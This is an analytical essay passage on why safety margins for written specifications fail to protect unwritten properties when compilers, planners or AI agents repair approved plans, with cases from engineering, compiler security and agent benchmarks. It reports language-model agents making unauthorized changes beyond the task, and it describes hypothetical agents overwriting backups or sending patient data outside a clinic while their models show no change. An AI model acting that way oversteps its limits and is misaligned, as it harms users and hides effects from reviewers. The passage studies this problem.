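A change can get past reviewers and cause a disaster without involving a tacit property. On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways, one directly above the other, collapsed in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. In the approved design, steel rods ran from the roof through the upper walkway to the lower one, so that each walkway passed its weight directly to the rods. The steel fabricator had trouble making this design and proposed what was in effect a repair to the approved plan, with one set of rods from the roof to the upper walkway and another from the upper walkway to the lower.

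The change made the upper walkway's connections carry both walkways, though it looks minor on a drawing. The National Bureau of Standards calculated the effect on each of those connections in *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982). The figures are in kips (1 kip is 1,000 pounds of force). The last row subtracts the expected strength from the estimated strength.

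| For one upper-walkway connection | Original rods | Changed rods |
|---|---|---|
| Load it had to be designed for | 20.3 | 40.7 |
| Minimum strength expected under the building code | 33.9 | 68 |
| Estimated actual strength | 20.5 | 18.6 |
| Margin | −13.4 | −49.4 |

Any competent reviewer who knew these figures would have refused the change, so strength would pass the counterfactual test. It fails the other two conditions. The city's building code required it in writing, though nobody had calculated the margin, and the original design didn't have it either. The Bureau concluded that the original connections would have held the loads present on the day, although they fell well short of the code.

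Laboratory tests could provide the basis for the missing calculation, though they could not do the same for the 3 a.m. message. The connection was not among the standard designs in the steel industry's manual, and the Bureau stated that nobody could be reasonably certain of its strength without a validated model or test data. The Bureau's engineers then built replicas, loaded them until they failed, and found that the results could predict the strength of the real connections.

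The original design kept the weight of the lower walkway off the upper one, and nobody had written that it had to stay that way. Someone might therefore call this a tacit property, but it mattered only because of the strength requirement. Checking the new connection against the written code would have revealed the problem without anyone having to guess what the reviewers had relied on.

The case also shows that people can approve a design without establishing that it is adequate. The contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all stamped the fabricator's drawings as reviewed. In *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988), the Missouri Court of Appeals found it reasonable to infer that the project engineer had never made the calculations the new arrangement required. When a technician asked about the change from one rod to two,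 the engineer replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He approved the drawings without reviewing the connection on the upper walkway. After part of the lobby roof collapsed during construction, the engineering firm later told the architects that it had checked the suspended walkways and found them satisfactory, but according to the court, it had checked only the steel in the roof.

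## Why margins for written properties do not protect unwritten ones

At the Hyatt Regency, the requirement that the walkways failed to meet was in the building code, and a calculation would have exposed the problem. Suppose instead that the engineers had done every calculation, and that every written property had plenty of room to spare. It is tempting to think that people can safely make small changes to such a plan, even where nobody has written any rules. The argument against this has three premises:

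1. A margin belongs to one property. It is the distance from a behaviour to the nearest behaviour that violates that property.
2. Knowing how far a behaviour is from violating one property puts no limit on how close it is to violating another, unless some further fact connects the two.
3. A specification neither contains nor implies the tacit approved properties of a plan.

Therefore, a margin for the specification, however large, does not by itself guarantee that an unwritten property of the approved plan will survive a change. The first and third premises are true by definition, so the argument depends mainly on the second, which is easiest to check with numbers.

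### An unwritten limit on a modelled variable

Suppose a plan takes a hospital's medication database offline for 4 hours. The specification allows up to 10 hours, so the margin for the written limit is 6 hours. The ward computers keep their own copy of the database, which expires after 4.1 hours. The reviewer knows this and would reject an outage longer than that, but nobody put this limit in the specification. The margin for the unwritten limit is only six minutes.

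Now a repair makes the outage 12 minutes longer. The outage is still 5.8 hours under the written limit, but the wards have no medication records for six minutes.

The result would be different if the ward copies lasted longer:

| Unwritten limit (hours) | Written margin | Unwritten margin | Does the unwritten property survive the change of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | 6 | 0.1 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
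| 9 | 6 | 5 | Yes |

An executor that knows only the written margin can't tell which row it is in. The written margin therefore doesn't show whether a change will do harm. A written margin of 6 covers an unwritten property exactly when that property's margin is at least 6, and nobody can check this without knowing what the property is.

Adding slack to a written property doesn't protect an unwritten one. If the hospital raised its written limit to 20 hours, the written margin would grow to 16 hours, but the wards would still have six minutes. A repair to the plan can even increase the written margin while violating an unwritten property. Suppose technicians need at least 3.5 hours to replace a faulty part while the database is offline, and the reviewer was relying on them to do it. Under the original limit, cutting the outage to 3 hours raises the written margin to 7 hours but leaves the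 technicians too little time to replace the part.

### Properties that depend on an unmodelled variable

The hospital's unwritten margin was small, but it existed. A stronger result holds when a property depends on something the model leaves out.

The clinic's model tracks times and record counts, but not where files are. Another repair could write the temporary copy to a slow external drive in the clinic's server room instead of the cloud. If both repairs keep every record and complete each step at the same time, finishing at 05:00, they are the same behaviour in the model, even though the cloud repair sends patient data to an outside company.

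To state this generally, let a and b be two real behaviours, and let m(a) and m(b) be the modelled behaviours that represent them. Suppose that m(a) = m(b), that a has property P, and that b lacks it. Choose any metric d on the modelled behaviours. The margin of a for P is the distance, measured in the model, from a to the nearest real behaviour that lacks P. Since b is one of the behaviours that lack P, the nearest one can't be farther away than b:

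margin of a ≤ d(m(a), m(b)) = d(m(a), m(a)) = 0

Distances are never negative, so the margin is exactly zero. The derivation uses only one other fact about d, that the distance from anything to itself is zero, and this holds for every metric. Weighting the modelled variables differently or using more computing power would therefore leave the margin at zero.

The model alone still does not define a margin for "patient data stays in the clinic". The derivation gets a number by sorting real behaviours into those that have the property and those that lack it, then measuring the distances between their modelled versions.

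More slack can fix a deadline margin of zero, but not a zero margin for keeping data in the clinic. The external-drive plan could finish hours earlier and that margin would still be zero, as long as some cloud plan could match its timing. Keeping the measured change small doesn't protect the data either. The hospital could add three minutes to its outage without harm, but the clinic's agent could send the data to another company and correctly report no change in the modelled behaviour.

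The result requires a pair of real behaviours that the model represents identically, and some plans have no such pair. Suppose the clinic's model counts temporary copies, and a new plan transfers the records directly between the two servers without making any. Then every real behaviour that matches the model's prediction satisfies "no temporary copy leaves the clinic", because there is no copy to send. The margin for that rule can be positive even though the model has no variable for location.

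### When a written property does protect an unwritten one

The second premise allows for facts that connect two properties, and the most important of these is implication. If every behaviour that satisfies the written property also satisfies the unwritten one, the margin for the written property also covers the unwritten one.

To see why, let W be the set of behaviours that satisfy the written property and U the set that satisfy the unwritten one, with W contained in U. Any behaviour outside U is then also outside W. The nearest violation of the unwritten property is therefore one of the violations of the written property, so it can't be closer than the nearest of those. For any behaviour in W:

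margin for U ≥ margin for W

If the ward copies lasted 12 hours, for example, an outage within the written limit of 10 hours would always end before they expired. The unwritten margin would be 8 hours and the written margin 6 hours, so the written margin would safely underestimate the unwritten one.

This doesn't protect tacit approved properties as they stand, because by definition the specification doesn't imply them. But people can protect a property without describing it, by writing down something stricter. If the hospital set its written limit at 4.05 hours, it would protect the ward copies without mentioning them. The clinic could forbid its agent to open any outside network connection during the move, provided that the model tracks connections. Such rules can also block harmless actions. The clinic's rule, for example, would stop the agent from downloading a harmless software update.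 Someone also has to know enough about the unwritten property to choose a rule that covers it.

### Using the transfer condition on an unwritten quantity

Another objection is that the transfer condition Qin and colleagues use doesn't require a written specification. The condition carries a score from one system to a similar one, and it applies to any score that satisfies the Hölder condition.

This is correct, and it works for the hospital. Let the score C be the time left on the ward copies when the database comes back. The original plan scores 0.1 hours, and each hour added to the outage reduces the score by one hour, so H and γ are both 1. If a repair changes the outage by at most 0.05 hours, the new score is at least 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 hours, and the copies outlast the outage. If the change may be as large as 0.2 hours, the bound is −0.1 hours, which does not guarantee that they will.

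But someone had to supply the score, its value for the original plan and the two constants. Anyone who has these could add the limit to the specification, which would make it a written property with an ordinary margin. With the theorem, we don't have to analyse the repaired plan from scratch, but we still have to find out what the reviewer cared about.

A reviewer's yes or no is also not enough to build the score. Suppose acceptable outages score 1 and unacceptable ones score 0. Outages of 4.1 and 4.1001 hours are 0.0001 hours apart, but their scores differ by 1, so with γ = 1 the constant H must be at least 10,000. Closer pairs on opposite sides of the limit require larger values, and no finite H works for all of them. Changing γ doesn't help. The reviewer would have to give a graded answer, such as the number of minutes to spare.

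For an unmodelled variable, the condition fails completely. The external-drive plan and the cloud plan are at distance zero, so the condition requires

|C(a) − C(b)| ≤ H · 0^γ = 0

Any score that distinguishes the two plans violates this, whatever H and γ are. To distinguish them without violating it, someone must first add the copy's location to the model.

### Small edits as evidence

People who change a working plan often assume that a small edit has left everything important unchanged. This is a judgement about probability, so it can be right even though no margin supports it.

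Suppose that any one of 100 small edits would fix a broken plan, but 2 of them would also destroy some unwritten property. An executor that picks an edit at random has a 98 percent chance of preserving the property. Experience with similar edits may be enough to make a reasonable estimate like this, even if nobody has identified the property. For a single low-stakes repair, that estimate may be enough assurance.

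The evidence gets weaker as repairs accumulate. If the executor makes 50 repairs, each with an independent 2 percent chance of breaking the property, the chance that all of them preserve it is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent.

The evidence can disappear if the executor doesn't choose edits at random. Suppose the two harmful edits are also the fastest, because they skip a precaution that takes time. An executor that always picks the fastest edit will choose a harmful one every time, even though 98 percent of the available edits are harmless. The relevant figure is how often the *chosen* edits do harm, which depends on what the executor was trying to achieve.

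Software offers a rough test of how far this kind of evidence can be trusted. Programmers who handle secret keys often write "constant-time" code, which goes through the same steps whatever the key is, so that an attacker can't learn the key by timing the program. A compiler may remove this protection when it translates the source code into machine instructions. Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of two popular compilers, for six types of processor. Of the 5,716 compiled programs, 429 (7.5 percent) contained at least one branch that depended on a secret, and 368 (6.4 percent) had at least one memory access that did.

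At least about 86 percent of the programs showed neither fault. The protection therefore probably survived in most of them, although the test could only find faults, not prove their absence. Survival also varied with the setting and was less likely on less common processors.

But the size of an edit was a poor guide to whether it was safe. When Schneider and colleagues made harmless-looking changes to this kind of protective code, such as moving one step into a separate function, compilers again introduced secret-dependent operations. They found no way to tell from the source code alone whether a pattern was safe.

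### Secrecy and other properties of sets of behaviours

The properties discussed so far are ones that a single behaviour either has or lacks. Others, such as certain kinds of secrecy, can be judged only across the whole set of behaviours that a system might produce. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) give these properties that name and show how a correct change can destroy one.

Their example is a system that holds a secret bit, either 0 or 1. The system may output 0, 1 or the secret itself, and nothing determines which. The security policy is that the possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A developer then refines the system, which means making it more specific without allowing any behaviour the original ruled out. The refined system always outputs the secret.

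| Secret bit | Possible outputs of the original | Possible outputs after refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The original satisfies the policy because both outputs are possible whatever the secret is. The policy restricts only which outputs are possible, not how likely they are. After the refinement, anyone who sees the output knows the secret.

Yet the refined system does nothing new. The original already allowed "the secret is 1 and the output is 1" and "the secret is 0 and the output is 0". Each remaining behaviour is at distance zero from one the original allowed, so it has the same margin as before for every property of single behaviours. Secrecy is lost because it depended on the behaviours that the refinement removed.

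The same thing could happen to a plan that leaves the executor some choice. A reviewer might approve several routes for a night guard, relying on the guard to vary them unpredictably. An executor that always picks the shortest route stays within the approved plan, but a burglar can soon learn the route.

Refinement is safe for any property that removing behaviours from the set cannot break. This includes every ordinary requirement on single behaviours, such as "never write to the network after reading a file", and some secrecy properties. One such secrecy property requires that any two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs can't create a mismatched pair, so refinement preserves it. The example system never had this property, because its output could vary between runs that started identically, so a reviewer who insisted on it would have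 rejected the original system.

The problem also occurs with realistic software components. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (2019) gives the example of a program whose processes share a stack, a simple data structure. Replacing an idealised stack with a correct practical version leaks information about a secret through the order in which the processes run. A stronger form of refinement prevents this. Developers usually prove refinement by matching the states of the two systems, but *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems* (2025) points out that this matching often has no direct connection to the security policy.

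### Compilers as a test case

Compilers provide an unusually strict test of whether guarantees about written properties also protect unwritten ones, because researchers have proved that many of the changes compilers make to programs preserve what the programming language's definition covers. Compilers make these changes, called optimizations, mainly to speed programs up. In this comparison, the source code is the approved plan, the compiler is an executor with permission to change it, and the language definition is the specification.

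D’Silva, Payer and Song (2015), in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization*, collected cases where they don't. The simplest is a function that does three things:

1. Read a secret key into a variable.
2. Use the key.
3. Set the variable to zero.

The programmer included step 3 so that the key wouldn't remain in memory, where an attacker might find it. But the program never reads the variable again, so by the rules of the language step 3 has no effect on the result, and an optimization called dead store elimination deletes it. GCC, a widely used compiler, does this by default whenever optimization is on. The key stays in memory even though the plan distance is only 1, the function returns the same result for every input, and several researchers have formally proved the optimization correct.

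In another of their examples, a program loads a secret only after checking that it is running with the right privileges. An optimization can reverse the order, so the program loads the secret first and overwrites it if the check fails. The variable ends up with the same value either way, but the secret has been in memory when it shouldn't have been.

D'Silva and colleagues use a game between a security analyst and a compiler writer to trace the problem to the model. The analyst picks a run of one version of a program, and the writer has to find a run of the other version that produces the same observations. If the writer can always do this, the two versions are equivalent. Who wins depends on what the analyst is allowed to observe.

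They play the game with a small function that stores a value and never uses it. If the analyst can observe only the function's inputs and outputs, deleting the stored value makes no observable difference, and the writer wins. If the analyst can also observe what remains in memory afterwards, the analyst wins. The edit and the method of proof are the same in both cases, and only the model changes. In the first model, the two versions are at distance zero, just as the external drive and the cloud are in the clinic's model.

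### How real compiler bugs fit the argument

These examples show that the gap exists but not whether it matters in practice. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Silent Bugs Matter*, looked for real cases in bug reports for the GCC and Clang compilers and in the change history of the Linux kernel. They filtered these to 4,827 candidate reports and spent about 1,500 person-hours examining them. They counted a case only if the program had no security problem without optimization and the compiler had followed the rules of the language.

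They found 122 such bugs, of 48 different types. This is not an estimate of how often compilers cause harm, because Xu and colleagues chose the candidates by searching for relevant categories and keywords. It does establish that correct changes have caused many different security failures in software that people use. They attribute the bugs to two root causes, which correspond roughly to two of the three kinds of tacit approved property:

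| Root cause | Bugs | Types | Closest kind of tacit property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit specification | 95 | 42 | Expressible in modelled variables |
| Orthogonal specification | 27 | 6 | Depends on a variable the model lacks |

An implicit specification is an assumption by the compiler that conflicts with what the programmer intended. In one case from the GCC reports, a function reads from a memory address and then checks whether the address was null, meaning empty. Reading from a null address is undefined in C, so compilers may assume that correct programs never do it. GCC took the earlier read as proof that the address was valid and deleted the check. But on some embedded devices, the read succeeds even when the address is null, and the check was the only protection.

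The programmer wanted the function to stop if the address was null. The compiler's model could express this property, since it is a condition on the value of an ordinary variable, but the specification doesn't require it in this situation. This group of bugs doesn't perfectly match the first kind of tacit property. Some of the bugs arise from hardware details, which are closer to missing variables. The specification also lets the compiler assume that the situation never arises, which goes further than leaving out the programmer's property.

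Someone could therefore blame the programmers for breaking the rules. Xu and colleagues surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C. Only 41.9 percent knew about security bugs of this type. They rated responsibility on a scale from 1 (entirely the programmer's) to 9 (entirely the compiler's), and the average was 5.81 for these bugs and 5.87 for those with an orthogonal specification. So on average they leaned slightly towards expecting the compiler to preserve properties that aren't in its specification.

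An orthogonal specification covers matters outside the language definition, such as how long a secret stays in memory or how long a calculation takes. The deleted key-erasing step falls under this kind of specification. The language definition has no variable for what remains in memory after a function finishes, so no margin that relies on that definition could protect the key.

Neither root cause corresponds to the third kind of tacit property, a judgment with no agreed defining condition, because the programmers in these cases could have said exactly what they wanted. Compilers therefore provide good evidence for the parts of the argument about missing rules and missing variables, but no evidence about judgments such as whether a 3 a.m. text message is acceptable.

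But reviewers can disagree even when the definition of a security failure is exact. In *CISB-Bench*, Pradhan, Saini and colleagues (2026) asked two reviewers to apply three written criteria to 429 programs from compiler bug reports, and the reviewers disagreed about 60 of them. After a third person settled the disagreements, 280 programs counted as compiler-introduced security bugs. That total isn't comparable with the earlier 122, because CISB-Bench's definition also includes errors by the compiler.

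Proofs of software written by AI agents also cover only what the specification includes. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software and prove it correct with an automated checker, which verified 49,280 conditions. In one component, an agent had swapped two inputs to the formula for generating encryption keys. Every condition passed, and the initial connection to an independent program appeared to work, but the first encrypted message failed. The public standard gives the correct order, but nobody had included it in the formal specification. The mistake was in the original code rather than introduced by a later change, but the proofs failed to detect it for the same reason.

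Philipp also mentions properties that none of the project's proof conditions expressed, such as whether the interface was smooth and visually acceptable. These are closer to the third kind, and people had to judge them.

### What happens when someone writes the property down

If the argument is right, blocking one harmful edit should give less protection than stating the property itself. The Linux kernel's history fits this. Its developers found that GCC was deleting a command that erased sensitive data, so they replaced it with one designed to survive optimization. According to Xu and colleagues, the replacement later failed under a new GCC optimization, and again when developers used Clang. Each failure required another patch. The developers had blocked the edits they knew about, but the compilers still did not have to preserve the property that no sensitive data remains in memory.

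Researchers have had more success with properties that they define formally and include in the proof. *Formalization of security* (2026) reports computer-checked proofs that two specialised compilers, Jasmin and a slightly modified version of CompCert, preserve constant-time code. It also reports that existing verified compilers mostly preserve this property, a finding it describes as perhaps surprising. An unwritten property can therefore survive in a system whose designers didn't set out to protect it, but researchers needed separate proofs to establish that this one had.

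Mainstream compilers still offer no such guarantee. *obliv-clang* (2026) gives an example in which Clang 21.1.0 takes code written to hide which table entry it reads and adds a branch that reveals the entry. The paper attributes this to optimizers prioritising correctness without accounting for this kind of secrecy.

A compiler discards programmers' comments before it optimizes anything, so a note such as "scrub memory" beside the key-erasing step does not affect whether the compiler keeps the step. An AI executor, by contrast, can read the note, work out why the step is there and keep it. The reliability of that protection would depend on how well the executor understood what the reviewer wanted.

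## Side effects on things the model leaves out

The models that planning software uses leave things out, just as a programming language's definition leaves out what remains in a computer's memory. These gaps are hard to notice because the software, by standard convention, assumes that an action doesn't change anything missing from its description.

### Actions change only what their descriptions list

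The convention comes from STRIPS, a planning program for robots at the Stanford Research Institute. An earlier system by the computer scientist Cordell Green treated planning as a search for a logical proof, so it needed explicit rules about what each action did *not* change. For example, to conclude that a box was still in place after the robot moved, the system needed a rule that moving the robot leaves objects where they are.

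The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* shows why a logical system needs rules about what actions leave unchanged. Suppose a system has one rule that painting an object changes its colour and another that moving an object changes its position. Someone paints a red object blue and then moves it from the house to the garden. The system can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rule excludes a change of colour during the move. Two more rules solve this, but a model with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of them. The frame problem is the challenge of describing what actions do without writing all these extra rules.

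*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) gives each action a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete. Every other fact carries over to the next state, with an exception for facts that depend on other facts. For example, if two boxes are next to each other and one of them moves, the program also deletes the fact that they are next to each other.

Assuming that an action changes only what its description mentions saves a lot of work, and most actions do leave most things alone. But the assumption also builds omissions into the model. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a rule that a robot keeps its coffee until it delivers it. As the chapter points out, this rule implies that the robot can't drop, drink or lose the coffee, and that nobody can steal it. The designer may never have considered these possibilities.

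Under the STRIPS assumption, an action changes only what its description lists as effects. Wellman (1990), in *The STRIPS Assumption for Planning Under Uncertainty*, interprets this as a statement about beliefs that assumes nothing about the world. So planning software may predict that something will stay the same only because nobody listed a change to it.

### A check that cannot fail

A model cannot represent a plan's side effects on things it leaves out. The clinic's model has no variable for where the temporary copy is, so it cannot represent a plan as sending patient data away.

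Adding the variable does not fully solve this. Suppose someone adds the fact "all patient data is in the clinic", which is true at the start, and requires it to stay true at every step. They forget to update the action that writes to cloud storage, so its only listed effect is still "a temporary copy exists". The software carries the new fact forward through every step of the cloud repair, and the check passes. It would pass for any plan, because no action in the model deletes the fact. The clinic would then have a formal proof that the plan keeps all patient data in the clinic, even though the plan copies patient data to the cloud.

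So whoever adds a variable must also work out which actions can change it. Indirect effects make this difficult. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard and updates its record of the cup's location. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. Similarly, the cloud company might automatically back up everything its customers upload, so a corrected description that lists one copy outside the clinic would miss the backups.

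Logicians can now state the convention and its exceptions concisely, which largely solves the technical frame problem but doesn't tell anyone which effects to list. Philosophers have asked how a robot could ever establish that it had accounted for all the consequences of an action, and a person who writes action descriptions has the same difficulty.

### Why repairs are not random edits

These gaps matter more than they would if executors chose repairs at random, because planning software usually looks for the lowest-cost plan. *Planning with Minimal Disruption* (Pozanco, Morales and colleagues, 2026) explains that in classical planning, an optimal plan is one with the lowest total cost of actions. That total includes only what someone has assigned a cost to.

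Suppose the clinic's local disk fills up on another night, and the agent finds three other places in the building for the temporary copy. Each repair replaces only the action that writes the copy, so each has a plan distance of 2 and finishes at 05:00. The model includes the money spent that night but not what is already on the backup drive.

| Where the temporary copy goes | Cost in the model | Cost outside the model | Full cost |
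|---|---|---|---|
| A new disk that a technician installs | $150 | $0 | $150 |
| A disk in the X-ray room | $40 | $20, for slower scans in the morning | $60 |
| The backup drive | $0 | $2,000, for the loss of last month's backups | $2,000 |

The agent chooses the backup drive. Neither plan distance nor the deadline margin distinguishes the three repairs, and a penalty for each changed action would add the same amount to all of them.

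The repair that uses the fewest resources in the model does the most damage because the model leaves out the backups. The backup drive counts as available only because the model treats the space they occupy as empty.

### Objectives that name only some of what people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about this kind of trade. They describe the world by L attributes, such as money, safety and convenience, and a person's utility U rises with each of them. The attributes share limited resources, so past some point one can increase only if another decreases. A machine changes the world to maximize an objective that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L.

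Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of these four attributes. The sum of their squares can be at most 100. Diversity and well-being are harder to measure than ad revenue, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement.

To see what happens, suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, that diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and that nothing can fall below 0. The system gradually shifts resources from the second pair to the first:

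| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout. Utility rises at first, then falls below its starting value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles at a final state, every unnamed attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unnamed attribute were higher, the machine could improve its score by lowering it and using the freed resources to raise a named attribute.

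That may be tolerable if the lowest values aren't too bad. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the outcome gets as bad as you like:

- For any level of utility, the possible states that reach that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns can produce this, under some further assumptions.
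- At least one unnamed attribute can fall far enough.

If both conditions hold, a machine that pushes its objective to the limit will eventually bring utility down to any level u, however low, or below it. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with utility of at least u, one has the highest score on the objective. From that state, the machine can score still higher by lowering an unnamed attribute and raising a named one. The new state must have utility below u, so a machine that keeps improving its score eventually has to bring utility below u.

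The same conditions hold for the clinic's repair. The model includes money but not the ability to restore old records, and decisions about disk space trade one off against the other.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that naming everything people value in the objective may not be enough to protect it. They consider objectives that increase with every attribute people value but may weigh the attributes differently than people do. They call a state optimizing if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that, if the set of possible states is bounded, such an objective can drive utility down to a level η or below exactly when some optimizing state has a utility of η or less.

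In their restaurant example, an agent's objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some objectives that increase with both are still highest when the restaurant serves as many meals as possible and satisfies nobody. The same could happen at the clinic if someone added the lost backups to the model but priced them at $10, because the backup drive would still be the cheapest option.

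Cross and colleagues prove only that such objectives exist. They stress that their proof does not show how likely training is to produce one, and they expect the most natural objectives to be well aligned if training imposes strict enough conditions.

### From indefinite optimization to one repair

Both theorems describe what happens as optimization approaches its limit, but an executor that makes one repair chooses from a finite list and stops. The main theorem therefore does not imply that any particular repair does harm. In the recommendation example, stopping partway would have given the best result.

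Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a more encouraging result about small changes. If a change is small enough and improves the objective, it also improves utility, provided that:

- the objective names the attributes that currently matter most to the person, relative to the resources they use;
- it values those attributes as the person does, given the present level of everything else;
- the machine wastes nothing, so it lowers unnamed attributes only to benefit named ones.

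The backup repair doesn't qualify. It saves $40 over the next cheapest repair by overwriting a month of backups worth $2,000, so the objective leaves out what matters most. The change isn't small either, because a single action overwrites the whole month. Plans are made up of whole actions, many of which have no smaller version.

Without the condition on waste, even the shortest run can do harm, because a machine might destroy a great deal of an unnamed attribute while gaining almost nothing on a named one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the only complete protection against this worst case is to switch the machine off immediately. Their result applies to the worst possible machine and does not predict how a typical one behaves.

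What does carry over to a single repair is the pressure towards savings that the model gets wrong. This pressure grows with the number of options. Suppose that 1 percent of the available repairs save money by using up something unmodelled, and that these are always cheaper than the rest. An executor considers n repairs at random and takes the cheapest. The chance that it picks a harmful one is 1 − 0.99^n:

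| Repairs considered | Chance of picking a harmful one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |

A more thorough search can make an executor more dangerous, even if it never increases the plan distance. A long series of repairs is also closer to the theorem's setting than a single repair, especially if nobody replaces what earlier repairs used up.

### How often AI agents exceed the task

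Agents built on language models don't have to rely on lists of effects, because they can, for example, read the label on a drive and infer that it holds backups. Two sets of tests from 2026 give some idea of how reliably these agents avoid unwanted changes, although neither involves repairing a plan that someone has already approved.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks that use simulated email, calendar and support-ticket tools. Each task has a goal and a separate list of changes that the user has authorized. Software records every change the agent makes, checks whether the result meets the goal, and flags any change that isn't on the list. (It makes a small exception for marking an email as read after dealing with it.)

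In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint, and the ticket system contains a related ticket. Four of the 11 models tested sent the reply and also commented on the ticket, which the user hadn't asked them to do.

Each model attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of all runs and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the goal. A test of the goal alone would have counted that 12.8 percent as complete successes.

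But most of the 12.8 percent comes from 45 tasks with ambiguous instructions, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent should ask which one the user means, so SABench counts any change as unauthorized. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run counts as meeting the goal. They account for 192 of the 252 runs that met the goal and included an unauthorized change. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1 percent of the runs that met the goal included an unauthorized change, which is a better guide to how often agents exceed a clear request while fulfilling it.

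The models differed much more in their side effects than in their success. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88 percent of runs, but DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorized changes in 23.9 percent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 percent. The rate of unauthorized changes was 9.4 percent when the item to be changed stood alone, and more than 20 percent when it belonged to a series or had related items in other tools.

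SABench measures whether agents had permission, and doesn't try to measure harm. Permission was sometimes unclear. When three people judged 106 of the possible changes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts, they reached a clear majority on only 78. They agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those.

The benchmark can detect these side effects because its simulated tools record every change. It therefore tests for changes that the goal leaves out, in a small world that its designers modelled completely. SABench would miss any action that the tools didn't record, just as the clinic's model misses the lost backups.

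*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 scenarios in which the user's request leaves out an important requirement that the agent can discover by exploring the simulated environment. In one example, which closely resembles the clinic's backup problem, a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space but wouldn't want it to delete active projects or files that have no backup.

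An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion. The best model tested, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 percent. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so this figure does not estimate how often agents fail at everyday requests. Some failures are omissions, such as not enlarging the text for a user with poor eyesight. Stronger models have also come out since the test. Still, the result shows that agents could miss discoverable requirements, and no change to a formal model would fix that.

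### Putting a number on side effects

Researchers have tried to discourage side effects without listing them, by penalizing change in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in the ideal case, if a machine held every unnamed attribute constant and its objective gave the named ones the same value the person does, every gain on the objective would be an equal gain in utility. They also say it is hard to make a machine do this for a large and unknown set of attributes.

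Two earlier measures approximate the ideal. In 2018, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which penalizes an agent for making states of the world harder to reach than if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase incurs a penalty because the agent can't restore it afterward. Alexander Turner and colleagues then developed attainable utility preservation, which gives the agent a set of extra goals that it doesn't pursue and penalizes any action that changes how well it could pursue them.

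Pozanco and colleagues offer a simpler measure for planning, which they call plan disruption. It counts the facts that differ between the start and the end of a plan:

D(π) = |I △ Γ(I, π)|

Here I is the set of facts true at the start, Γ(I, π) is the set true after plan π, and △ gives the facts in exactly one of the two sets.

In the paper's example, a truck has to deliver two packages. Two plans do this at the same cost, but one leaves the truck in a different city and the other brings it back to where it started. The first plan has a disruption of 6, because the truck and both packages each lose an old location and gain a new one. The second has a disruption of 4. The measure therefore favours returning the truck, although nobody made that a goal.

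Now apply it to the clinic's backup drive. The effect of overwriting the backups depends on what is in the model:

| What the model contains | Disruption from losing the backups |
|---|---|
| Nothing about backups | 0 |
| The fact "last month's backups exist", but no action that deletes it | 0 |
| The same fact, and an action that deletes it | 1 |

The measure detects the loss only if someone has added both the fact and the effect to the model. The older measures have the same limitation if they use the same model. Relative reachability compares which of the model's states can still be reached, and these are the same for two outcomes that the model represents identically. Attainable utility preservation gives both outcomes the same penalty if its extra goals depend only on the modelled state.

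Agents that learn from experience are an exception. If an agent overwrites backups and later can't recover a system that its extra goals depend on, it may learn not to overwrite backups. But it can learn this only if the harm shows up in something it observes. The harm from copying patient data to another company's servers might never show up that way.

Even when a model contains the right facts, a count of changes can be misleading. Losing a month of backups adds 1 to the disruption, while parking a truck in another city adds 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar point that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made about the frame problem. Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so turning the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. How much an action changes therefore depends on which facts people count.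 Pozanco and colleagues count all facts equally and suggest, as future work, letting users assign weights.

Plan disruption also ignores temporary changes. Suppose the clinic's model does record the location of every copy, and a repair uploads the patient data to an outside company and deletes the upload before morning. The upload leaves no difference between the start and end states, so it adds nothing to the score. Pozanco and colleagues also tested an approximation that adds a penalty whenever an action departs from the starting state, which would add 1 for the upload. They regard counting temporary changes as an inaccuracy, but here the reviewer would want them counted.

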